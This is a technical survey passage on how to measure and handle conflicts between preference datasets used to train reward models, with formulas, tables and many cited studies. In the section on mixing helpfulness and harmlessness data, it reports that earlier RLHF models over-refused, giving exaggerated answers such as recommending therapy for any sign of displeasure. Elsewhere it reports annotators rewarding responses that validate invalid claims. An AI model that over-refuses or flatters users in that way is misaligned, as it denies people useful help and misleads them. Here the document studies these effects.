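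A split-half baseline accounts for both sources of randomness. The developer divides A at random into two halves, trains a model on each and computes the distance between them, then does the same for B. The distance between half of A and half of B is evidence of a difference only to the extent it exceeds these baselines. All the halves should be the same size, because models trained on less data vary more. If reward models from two halves of the same dataset disagree on 18% of test comparisons, and models from half of A and half of B disagree on 27%, only the extra 9 percentage points are evidence that A and B differ. Repeating the random splits shows how much the baseline itself varies.

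The baseline also depends on how the developer splits the data. If comparisons with the same prompt appear in both halves, the halves look more alike than two independently collected datasets would. Splitting by comparison also leaves the same annotators in both halves, so splitting by annotator gives a stricter baseline, which tests whether A and B differ more than two random groups of A's annotators do. The baseline removes noise but not the effect of unfamiliar text, because both halves of a dataset contain the same kinds of prompts and responses.

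The table compares the distances. Its third column gives their values for a dataset without noise and a copy with every label reversed.

| Distance | What it needs | Reversed copy | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | Shared comparisons, ideally with several labels each | 1 | Upper and lower limits on error | Few datasets share comparisons |
| Excess joint error | Two separate models and one shared model | 1 | Minimum total loss for any single model | Near 0 if the model can tell the datasets apart |
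| Cross-evaluation gap | One model per dataset | 1 | Upper limit on excess joint error | Mixes conflict with poor generalisation |
| Labelled discrepancy | One model trained on A and the reversed B | 1 | Largest change in any model's error | Near its maximum if the model can tell the datasets apart |
| Optimal transport dataset distance | Features and labels, but no training | 0 | A proper metric, with no limit on error | Can't detect a complete reversal |
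| EPIC | Two reward models and a set of responses | 1 | Upper limit on regret | Needs responses like those of the optimal policies |
| STARC | Two reward models and a set of responses | Maximum | Upper and lower limits on worst-case regret | Training may never reach the worst case |

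## What do existing preference datasets disagree about?

A developer can tell from a single number that two preference datasets conflict, but not whether they conflict over refusals, jokes or bullet points. Movva and colleagues found conflicts among seven public datasets by using a method that splits a dataset's preferences into separate issues.

### Finding issues that nobody specified in advance

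The method starts with an embedding model, which turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives

$$e_\Delta = e(y_A) - e(y_B).$$

The two responses appear in random order, so the order doesn't depend on which one the annotator preferred. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then represents the difference between the responses in each pair as 32 features, only about four of which are nonzero for any given pair. Because the network must reconstruct the difference from those few features, each feature tends to capture a single recurring contrast, such as "uses emojis". A positive value means response A shows more of the feature, and a negative value means response B does.

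Next, a language model looks at five pairs with large values of a feature and describes the feature in words. Another model uses that description to assign values to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if those values correlate with the feature's own values.

The labels come in at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

$$\Pr(c = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta).$$

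Here z_j is the value of feature j and ℓ_Δ is the difference in word count. Annotators often prefer longer responses, so without the length term, a feature like "gives examples" could seem to be preferred only because it makes responses longer. Movva and colleagues convert β_j into the change in predicted win rate when a response has the feature, with length held constant.

To check how much the features capture, Movva and colleagues predicted labels from the features and compared the result with a reward model trained on the same data. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's gain over chance, but this varied from 93% for LMArena to only 30% for HH-RLHF, where they miss most of what the reward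 model learns. One likely reason is that the features describe responses without their prompts. When the researchers let an embedding-based predictor combine prompt and response, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

The features also match some of the reasons people give. In Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and their co-authors collected, some annotators explained their choices. According to an AI judge, 60.4% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

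### Refusals, jokes and tone

The sharpest disagreement is over refusals. LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena) is a public website where users vote between two models' replies. In its data, refusing a request lowers a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values for this feature, they found that one response had usually refused a toxic request and the other had often complied with unsafe content. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowers the win rate by 14 points. The table shows related features from four of the datasets, including the preference mixture for Tulu 3, an open language model.

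| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 | 15% |

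The directions are informative, but the sizes can't be compared across datasets because Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each one. For example, the LMArena feature "refuses the user's request" may cover requests for erotic fiction, while the HH-RLHF feature concerns violence and crime.

A fairer comparison used 12 general features, with an AI judge marking which response showed more of each one in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on LMArena and on Reddit, where labels come from comment upvotes, but lower it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone raises it on LMArena but lowers it in PRISM more than any of the other features. Reddit users favour responses that take a critical stance and emphasise harms, which annotators in Community Alignment tend to reject.

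Not all of these differences are conflicts of values. The same person might like a joke in a Reddit thread and dislike it in a chatbot's answer. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points, even though 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that annotators rejected these responses because they were irrelevant. When one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping to help the environment. A reward model trained on these labels might still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability where they are relevant, so the difference could affect model behaviour even if it doesn't reflect what the annotators value.

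### Issues on which a dataset is silent

Labels can reveal a preference only about something that varies between the two responses, so the preferences a dataset can measure depend on how researchers generated its responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with a subject such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted for diverse values and differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

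None of the 31 features that Movva and colleagues report for Community Alignment is about refusing a request, so the data can't show whether its annotators agree with LMArena's users about refusals. Recording the effect as zero would make Community Alignment appear neutral on refusals, when the accurate entry is "unknown". For this reason, Movva and colleagues leave a dataset out of the comparison on any feature that occurs in fewer than 5% of its pairs.

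### Changing a thousand labels

Movva and colleagues tested whether LMArena's votes against refusals affect a trained model by reversing the labels of up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature. They then trained a reward model on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. A model trained on the original labels chose the safe response in 8.9% of the safety questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Reversing 1,000 labels raised this to 46.2%. Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

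Both versions contained the same text, so the labels must have caused the improvement, and any measure of divergence between the inputs is zero. The average disagreement between the versions is also small. LMArena's two releases contain roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering, and the 1,000 reversed pairs are probably no more than a few percent of what remained. An average over all comparisons can therefore be close to zero even when two datasets conflict on a single very important issue.

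The experiment doesn't prove that users voted against these responses because they were refusals. Movva and colleagues note that their features only correlate with annotators' choices, though a model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal. The experiment tested a reward model, and a language model trained with it might change less.

Random changes to labels do far less damage. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reversed 30% of the labels in each of four datasets at random. Reward models trained on the altered data kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, and at least 92% on LMArena data. The paper, an early attempt to compare preference datasets systematically, used three measures: how much accuracy improves with more data, how well training withstands random label errors, and how different the two responses in a pair are. These help a developer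 judge whether a dataset is large, clean and varied enough, but they don't measure what its annotators prefer, because all three would stay about the same if a developer reversed every label in the dataset, including those in its test set.

*When Data is the Algorithm*, which checks the labels in DPO datasets with a separate reward model, has a similar limitation. In four of its five datasets, the reward model's rankings matched only 70–80% of the labels. The other 20–30% might be mistakes, or they and the reward model might reflect different values. The study treats them as possible errors and filters them out, which improves benchmark scores but could remove evidence of a value conflict.

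### Comparing datasets by named traits

Another approach is to start with a list of traits. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compiled one from earlier research and online discussions of how models behave. For each pair, an AI judge marks which response is, say, more polite, or that neither is. The strength of a trait is then

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance},$$

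where relevance is the share of pairs in which the responses differ on the trait, and Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how often people chose the response with more of it, adjusted for chance. Because the responses are in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so κ is 2p − 1 if people chose that response in a share p of the relevant pairs. Suppose the responses differ in politeness in 40% of pairs, and people choose the more polite one in 75% of those. Then κ is 0.5 and the strength is 0.2. This equals the share of all pairs in which the more polite response won (30%) minus the share in which it lost (10%).

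In a sample from LMArena, the most rewarded traits were structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16). Refusing had a strength of only −0.05, while Movva and colleagues found a 31-point penalty. The two results are roughly consistent because strength counts every pair, including the many in which neither response refuses. Multiplying 31 points by the 16% of pairs with the refusal feature gives about 5 points. A developer who looked only at strength could easily overlook the penalty for refusing.

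Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM's annotators, like LMArena's users, favoured verbose, confident and factually correct responses, but preferred more polite and less casual language than LMArena's users did. This supports Movva and colleagues' finding of a clash over tone, which used a different judge and a different way of choosing features. Like the results for the learned features, these are correlations. For example, more structured responses may win because they are also more complete.

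Named traits can also be broken down by context. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines one trait, how far a response validates the user's claim or opinion. An AI judge rated the responses. The table shows the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more validating minus the share in which it was less validating, in percentage points. This is the same calculation as strength.

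| Comparisons | LMArena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Low-stakes claims | +7.8 | +12.5 | +1.0 |
| High-stakes claims | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

LMArena and HH-RLHF show a similar preference for validation overall, but as the stakes rise, that preference roughly doubles in LMArena and mostly disappears in HH-RLHF. On invalid moral claims, where validation is most clearly a fault, LMArena's users reward it heavily and Community Alignment's annotators slightly penalise it (−2.3 points). That penalty may not differ from zero, because some of these categories contain little more than 100 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 10 points. The gap between LMArena and Community Alignment is too large for a margin of error that size to explain.

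Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that instructions may explain part of the difference between LMArena and Community Alignment. LMArena's users vote for whatever they like, while Community Alignment asks people to think about values. If so, the same people might produce different labels under different instructions, and some apparent conflicts between groups are due to differences in what they were asked.

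### Disagreement inside a single dataset

A dataset's average preference can hide large differences among its annotators. In Community Alignment, the average annotator prefers lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. Annotators of other datasets also often disagree about style. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that preferred response length contributed to 38% of the disagreements they sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, respectively. Two datasets may therefore differ on bullet points because of which annotators labeled more pairs.

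People also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where one annotator had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello", which was "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, so annotators with many repeated ratings must have been more consistent than those with few.

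In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, annotators rated paired prompts inconsistently in 35.7% of cases (240 of 673). This probably overstates the inconsistency, because the prompts in four of the seven pairs differed in how harmful they were, and a careful annotator would have scored them differently. On the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. One annotator scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

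If these errors were random, they would weaken a dataset's apparent preferences without reversing them. Noise may therefore explain why two datasets show the same preference at different strengths, but it less easily explains why they show opposite preferences.

But the errors in PluriHarms are partly systematic. The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm labels more permissive. Part of the rating gap may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, two datasets with different shares of inconsistent annotators could appear to disagree about harm.

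Noise can also look like a conflict between groups. MultiPref has labels from two crowdworkers and two experts for every pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) took the 2,885 pairs on which the members of each group agreed with each other, and found that the two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Jha regards this as a minimum because such pairs tend to be easier.

Chance alone could produce the 9.2%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a separate study of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, people who judged the same comparison again chose the same response 68% of the time. We would expect that rate if each person had an 80% probability of picking a given response, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If all four of MultiPref's annotators shared that probability, both groups would be unanimous in 46% of cases, and unanimous for opposite responses in 5%. Opposite winners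 would then make up 11% of the unanimous pairs, even though the groups had identical preferences. With a probability of 90%, they would make up 2.4%. The 9.2% is therefore weak evidence that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Findeis and colleagues found that both groups in MultiPref reward much the same traits, with the experts' preferences somewhat weaker.

These checks are impossible for many datasets. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that HH-RLHF had about 115 annotators but doesn't record who labelled which pair. Jha points out that only one person rated each conversation in PRISM, so the dataset can show whether people agree with themselves but not whether they agree with each other about the same responses.

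### One vector for each dataset

The win-rate changes can be collected into a vector for each dataset, b_A = (b_A1, …, b_Am), with one entry per feature. Two datasets conflict on feature j if b_Aj and b_Bj have opposite signs and both differ clearly from zero. A developer could also reduce the comparison to a single similarity score,

$$s(A,B) = \frac{\sum_j q_j\, b_{Aj}\, b_{Bj}}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_j\, b_{Aj}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j q_j\, b_{Bj}^2}},$$

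where q_j is the share of pairs in which feature j appears. The score ranges from −1 for opposite preferences to 1 for the same preferences up to scale.

The score can hide disagreements that are visible in the vector. Suppose structured formatting appears in 50% of pairs and raises the win rate by 20 points in both datasets. Refusals appear in 10% of pairs, and lower the win rate by 30 points in A but raise it by 30 points in B. The similarity is then 0.38, which suggests mild agreement, even though the datasets have opposite preferences on refusals. It is better to read the vector entry by entry, with a margin of error for each.

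Length needs its own entry because the regression holds it constant. If annotators in A like long responses and those in B like short ones, the conflict appears in γ and not in any of the β's. Preferences that depend on the prompt are harder to include because a single entry, like an average difference vector, averages over every kind of request. The validation results show that separate entries for different kinds of request would help.

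The vectors are comparable only if entry j means the same thing in both. Separately trained autoencoders produce their own features in their own order, often with opposite signs. For example, one may have a feature for "refuses harmful requests" and the other a feature for "complies with harmful requests". Movva and colleagues also standardise each feature within its dataset, so equal coefficients can correspond to different amounts of a trait such as informality.

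One remedy is to match features by their descriptions. Movva and colleagues tried this on two sets of features learned from HH-RLHF with different embedding models, and judged the matched features to be very similar. But one match paired a feature about withholding instructions for "harmful or rude" actions with one about brief responses that lack detail. The second description doesn't mention harm, which is what a developer looking for value conflict would care about. Matching features across two different datasets should be even harder. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) adds that two features may have similar descriptions but respond to different text, and that one autoencoder may split a feature that another keeps whole. It therefore allows a feature to correspond partly to several others.

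Training one autoencoder on both datasets avoids the matching. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a shared set of features to find what appears more often in one dataset than another. That comparison doesn't use preference labels, but a developer could regress each dataset's labels on the shared features and get two comparable vectors of coefficients. If one dataset is much larger, most of the autoencoder's features may come from it, so the developer should train on equal-sized samples from each.

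The last option, which Movva and colleagues chose, is to write a list of features and have an AI judge score them in every dataset. Scoring twelve features on 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets takes 600,000 judgements, although the toolkit of Findeis and colleagues needs fewer calls to the judge because it rates several traits at once. The developer can make the list by learning features on each dataset separately and pooling the descriptions. The vectors won't show a conflict over anything missing from the list.

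## What happens when conflicting datasets are trained on together?

A developer who finds that two datasets disagree about refusals may still want to train on both, because each also contains preferences the model should learn. Where the model can't satisfy both, training on them together produces a compromise, which the developer can influence by choosing how much weight each dataset gets.

### How much a mixture can cost each dataset

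Ben-David and colleagues analyse training on a weighted mixture of a source and a target. With weight α on the target, the weighted error of a predictor h is

$$\varepsilon_\alpha(h) = \alpha\,\varepsilon_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_S(h).$$

Their Lemma 4 limits how far this can be from the error on the target alone:

$$|\varepsilon_\alpha(h) - \varepsilon_T(h)| \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T) + \lambda\Big).$$

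The left side equals (1 − α) times the difference between h's errors on the two datasets. The steps in the proof of Theorem 2 show that this difference is at most half the divergence plus λ.

Suppose the divergence is 0.4, λ is 0.3 and the weights are equal. The limit is then 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.25. The lemma covers a single target, so a developer who cares about both preference datasets has to apply it twice. Swapping the datasets leaves the divergence and λ unchanged and replaces 1 − α with α. At equal weights, the error on either dataset is within 0.25 of the error on the mixture. With a weight of 0.9 on dataset A, the limit is 0.05 for A and 0.45 for B.

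These limits are loose. If a model is the best possible on an equal mixture, its errors on the two datasets add up to the joint error λ, so neither can exceed 0.30. Its error on the mixture is 0.15, so the lemma would allow 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40 on either dataset. In general, adding the two errors gives a limit of λ, while the lemma gives λ plus a quarter of the divergence. For the best model on an equal mixture, the joint error is therefore the useful quantity, and including the input divergence only loosens the limit.

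Ben-David and colleagues also derive the best weight for a single target. Leaving out constants, their bound on the target error is

$$f(\alpha) = 2B\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}} + 2(1-\alpha)A.$$

Here β is the share of training examples that come from the target, and A is half the divergence plus λ, ignoring sampling error. B is roughly the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples. The first term accounts for error from limited data and is lowest when α equals β, which weights every example equally. The second accounts for error from source data that doesn't fit the target and is zero when α is 1. Once the target has at least (VC dimension)/A² examples, the best α is 1, and even an unlimited amount of source data would only do harm.

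In the example above, A is 0.5. For a linear probe on 4,096 features, the threshold is 4,097/0.25, or about 16,400 comparisons. If both datasets are larger than that, minimising the bound means training only on the target dataset, whether that is dataset A or dataset B. This doesn't help a developer who wants both behaviours, because the choice of weight then depends on how much each behaviour matters, which no bound can determine.

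Ben-David and colleagues tested the formula on sentiment analysis, with clothing reviews as the target. The weight that minimised an approximation of the bound also gave a low test error in each case. But the approximation left out λ, so the experiment doesn't cover sources whose labels conflict with the target's.

With more than two datasets, pairwise distances can exaggerate the problem. Suppose the target is half coding questions and half casual conversation. A coding dataset and a conversation dataset are each far from it, but an equal mixture of the two might match it closely. Ben-David and colleagues therefore prove a second bound, which uses the distance between the target and the mixture as a whole.

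### What one reward model learns from opposite labels

If annotators disagree about a single pair of responses, the reward model gives a higher score to the one most of them prefer, but with three or more responses, it can score another response above the majority's favorite. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order a, b, c, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. The table shows how often annotators prefer each response to the others.

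| Reply | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| b | 0.40 | – | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| c | 0.40 | 0 | – | 0.20 |

A reward model trained on these comparisons gives b the highest score, although most people prefer a to b. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they had. They prove more generally that if every pair of responses is equally common and the model can assign any scores, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate. This is equivalent to ranking them by Borda count, a voting rule.

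The reason is that at the lowest loss, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero. Apart from a small penalty on large scores, this means that

$$\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} \Pr(y \succ y').$$

The left side is the sum of the model's predicted win rates for response y, and the right side is the sum of the actual win rates. The predicted sum rises with the score of y, so responses with higher average win rates get higher scores. In the example, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for b, 0 for a and −1.24 for c. The model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer b to a, but only 40% do.

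If the developer removed c, reply a would win, even though nobody ranks c first. The outcome of combining two groups' labels therefore depends on the size of each group and the available responses, as well as on how much the groups disagree. In this example, the groups disagree on two of the three pairs, and they would still do so if one group made up 90% of the annotators. The disagreement rate of 2/3 correctly signals conflict, but it doesn't show which group's preferred reply will win.

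Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income applicants would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are US government grants for low-income students. A reward model trained on all the applicants' choices favours leaving the grants out, even though a minority badly need the information. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each response from comparisons alone. A distance computed from the same comparisons has the same limitation, so it can estimate how many people a compromise disappoints but not how much it disappoints them.

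Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, on the harmless part, and on both together. They measured each model's accuracy on helpful pairs and its "jailbreak rate", which is how often it scored the harmful answer above the safe one on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

| Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpful pairs | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
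| Helpful part | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmless part | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

Adding the harmless part lowered accuracy on helpful pairs by 4.4 percentage points. A developer relying on cross-evaluation would have expected a larger drop, because the model trained only on the harmless part was 23.1 points less accurate on those pairs than the model trained on the helpful part. Jailbreak rates differed much more than the 4.4 points seen in accuracy. The combined model's rate was 25.1%, compared with 3.7% for the better of the two models trained on a single part.

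The last column comes from a different type of reward model, which predicts a mean and a variance for each response's score. r² is the share of the variation in scores that the responses account for, and the rest is due to hidden context. r² was much lower for the combined data than for either dataset alone. In a second version of the method, it was 0.63 and 0.53 for the separate datasets and 0.41 for the combined data. A developer can compute r² before training a language model, so it is a promising warning sign. But this result comes from a single pair of datasets, and noisy labels would lower r² too. Tests on many pairs would be needed to show whether a larger drop in r² means a larger behavioural tradeoff.

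### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data

Bai and colleagues had studied the same tradeoff in more detail in 2022. They trained reward models of several sizes on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. For the larger models, average accuracy on the two kinds of data rose steeply as the mixture moved away from either extreme, then changed little, so most of the loss in accuracy came from leaving one kind of data out entirely. For the smaller models, average accuracy rose more gradually to a peak near the middle.

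Measuring the distance between inputs would have been misleading here. Bai and colleagues fitted a detector of unusual prompts to helpfulness data. It detected harmful requests with an AUC of about 0.85, which rose to 0.94 with ten harmful examples. The detector worked best with features from the largest models, which also handled mixed data best. A developer who took the separation between helpfulness prompts and harmful requests as a sign of conflict would have expected those models to handle mixed data worst.

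A language model can still be unbalanced even if its reward model has learned both datasets. Earlier in the project, many of the language models trained with RLHF gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues believe that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough, since declining to answer is easier to learn than being useful. Their annotators had also chosen the *more harmful* of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Using a larger share of helpful prompts during RLHF partly solved the problem.

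None of the distances discussed so far would have predicted this imbalance. They compare datasets or reward models, but it arose from how easily the language model could earn each kind of reward.

### Keeping only the comparisons that agree

Conflict can also be measured one comparison at a time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single*, the preprint of *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, consider data labelled under κ different criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness. They train a reward model r_k for each criterion k. If annotators labelled a comparison under criterion k, its preference divergence is

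$$\mathrm{PD} = -\sum_{k' \ne k}\big[r_{k'}(x,y_w) - r_{k'}(x,y_l)\big].$$

Suppose annotators chose a response for its honesty. The other reward models score it 0.5 higher than the rejected response for helpfulness and 0.3 higher for following instructions, but 0.2 lower for truthfulness. The preference divergence is −0.6, so the other criteria support the choice on balance. A positive value would mean they oppose it.

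With only two datasets, A and B, the preference divergence of a comparison from A is positive exactly when B's reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. The share of positive values is therefore the error rate of B's reward model on A, which is the starting point for cross-evaluation.

The term comes from a version of DPO that rewards all the criteria equally, with the loss −log σ(κM + PD) on each comparison, where M is the reward margin. Zhang and colleagues ask which comparisons a developer should keep so that ordinary DPO on them also makes this combined loss small. Let q be the share of comparisons kept. Suppose the trained model's margins lie between c₁ and c₂ on the kept comparisons and average at most c₀ on the rest, where the average of −log σ(κM) is at most ℓ. The combined loss then lies between

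$$-q\log\sigma\big(\kappa c_2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}[\mathrm{PD}]\big) - (1-q)\log\sigma\big(\kappa c_0 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\mathrm{PD}]\big)$$

and

$$-q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}\big[\log\sigma(\kappa c_1 + \mathrm{PD})\big] + (1-q)\big(\ell - \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\log\sigma(\mathrm{PD})]\big).$$

Keeping the comparisons with the most negative preference divergence (PD) minimizes both limits on the loss, provided that c₂ exceeds c₀ by enough (1.5 for four criteria with rewards between 0 and 1). Intuitively, the loss is steepest where PD is most negative, so a given increase in the margin reduces it most there. Another selection could still give a lower loss, since the loss may fall anywhere between the two limits.

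To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, which has separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. They labelled each comparison by one randomly chosen criterion, and varied how often they chose each criterion so that 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels contradicted the overall preference. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. Before DPO, the model scored 14.0%.

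| Comparisons used for DPO | 10% conflict | 20% conflict | 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.1% | 18.1% | 16.4% |
| Random 30% | 19.6% | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| 30% with the highest preference divergence | 12.3% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| 30% with the lowest preference divergence | 26.1% | 25.2% | 24.7% |
| 30% chosen with a single reward model | 23.3% | 22.6% | 21.8% |

The selected 30% beat the full dataset at every level of conflict. It even beat the full dataset relabelled by the average of all four scores, which reached 22.2%. Training on the comparisons with the highest preference divergence left the model worse than it had been before DPO.

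Avoiding conflict explains only part of the improvement. A comparison has a very negative preference divergence when one response is clearly better on several criteria, so the method also selects for large differences in quality. The last row of the table roughly indicates the size of this effect. It shows the result of selecting comparisons with a single reward model trained on all the labels, which treats conflict as ordinary noise. This achieved between 44% and 64% of the method's improvement over the full dataset.

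The first row is among the best evidence that a measure of label conflict can predict the results of training. The three versions of the dataset appear to contain the same comparisons, since relabelling them by a common rule gave identical results. An input divergence between them would therefore be zero, yet the win rate fell steadily as the share of conflicting labels rose. However, the researchers could count the conflicts only because UltraFeedback scores every response on every criterion. AlpacaEval 2 measures overall quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model lost one behaviour as it gained another.

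### Mixing data or merging models

Instead of mixing the data, a developer can train a separate model on each dataset and combine their parameters. The simplest version adds up the changes that each round of training made to the original parameters θ₀:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i w_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0).$$

Here θ_i are the parameters after training on dataset i, and w_i is its weight. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin et al., 2025) compared the two approaches using DPO on ten preference datasets. The table shows the average percentage improvement over the starting model in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

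| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture set by rules of thumb | 3.85% | 0.18% |
| Mixture selected with a reward model | 7.68% | 1.21% |
| Mixture selected with a conflict metric | 10.16% | 1.53% |
| Best of 12 existing merging methods | 13.00% | 2.45% |
| New merging method | 14.97% | 3.36% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is generally better than mixing, but their results depend heavily on the method. On each model, only three of the 12 existing merging methods beat the best mixture, and only one method did so on both models. The averages also combine uneven gains. With the new method on Llama, harmlessness improved by 34.7% and helpfulness by only 1.4%.

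Yang and colleagues chose training data using Hummer, a metric of conflict among preference datasets, and this worked better than rules of thumb, which suggests that measuring conflict before training can be useful. But selecting data with an ordinary reward model achieved about 60% of the same advantage on Llama, and more than that on Mistral. As with preference divergence, a large part of the benefit may come from choosing better data in general. The study didn't test whether higher conflict scores predict larger losses.

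In one of their results, training on PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar, two datasets that cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, raised Llama's honesty score by 1.9% but lowered Mistral's by 18.6%. A distance computed only from the datasets is the same for both models, so it can't predict this difference. A distance that uses a model's own features might, but nobody has tested that here.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) merged small GPT-2 models trained on different preference datasets. Merging the DPO models for the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF lowered their scores by 0.027 and 0.026. Merging those for the helpful part and UltraFeedback lowered them by 0.036 and 0.014. The total drop was nearly the same for both pairs, although helpfulness and harmlessness would seem much more likely to conflict. Merging helpful and harmless models trained to imitate the preferred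 responses lowered scores about four times as much as merging the DPO models. So the training method mattered more than the choice of datasets, at least for these two pairs.

The same paper measured how much the parameter changes from different datasets overlapped. The overlap was about ten times smaller for DPO than for imitation, but the losses from merging differed by less than that. So even a measure taken from the parameters after training tracked the losses only loosely.

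Merging also has problems. *Merge and Guide* (2025) gives an example in which merging two models, each trained on a single reward, falls far short of the best model for a combination of the rewards. Training each model on a different blend of both rewards before merging works better, so some mixing may be useful even for a developer who plans to merge. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that separate models trained on mathematics, code and instruction following stopped improving at different points. A model trained on a mixture in a single run might therefore overtrain on one subject before it has finished learning another. This means the training schedule can cause a drop in performance after combined training even when the datasets don't conflict.

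### Telling the model which preference applies

Some conflicts disappear once the model knows whose preference to follow. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, collected dilemmas that have different right answers for people with opposite preferences, such as taking or avoiding risks. Their method, preference-paired fine-tuning, names the preference in the prompt and trains on both answers at once. The loss for each dilemma x is

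$$-w_+\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,p^+) \;-\; w_-\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,p^-),$$

where p⁺ and p⁻ are descriptions of the two preferences, y⁺ and y⁻ are the matching answers, and w₊ and w₋ are weights. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B chose the right answer to multiple-choice questions.

| Training | First preference | Opposite preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 63.5% |
| First preference only | 85.3% | 35.3% |
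| Opposite preference only | 33.7% | 85.6% |
| Both, ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1% | 74.2% |
| Both, paired fine-tuning | 88.3% | 81.8% |

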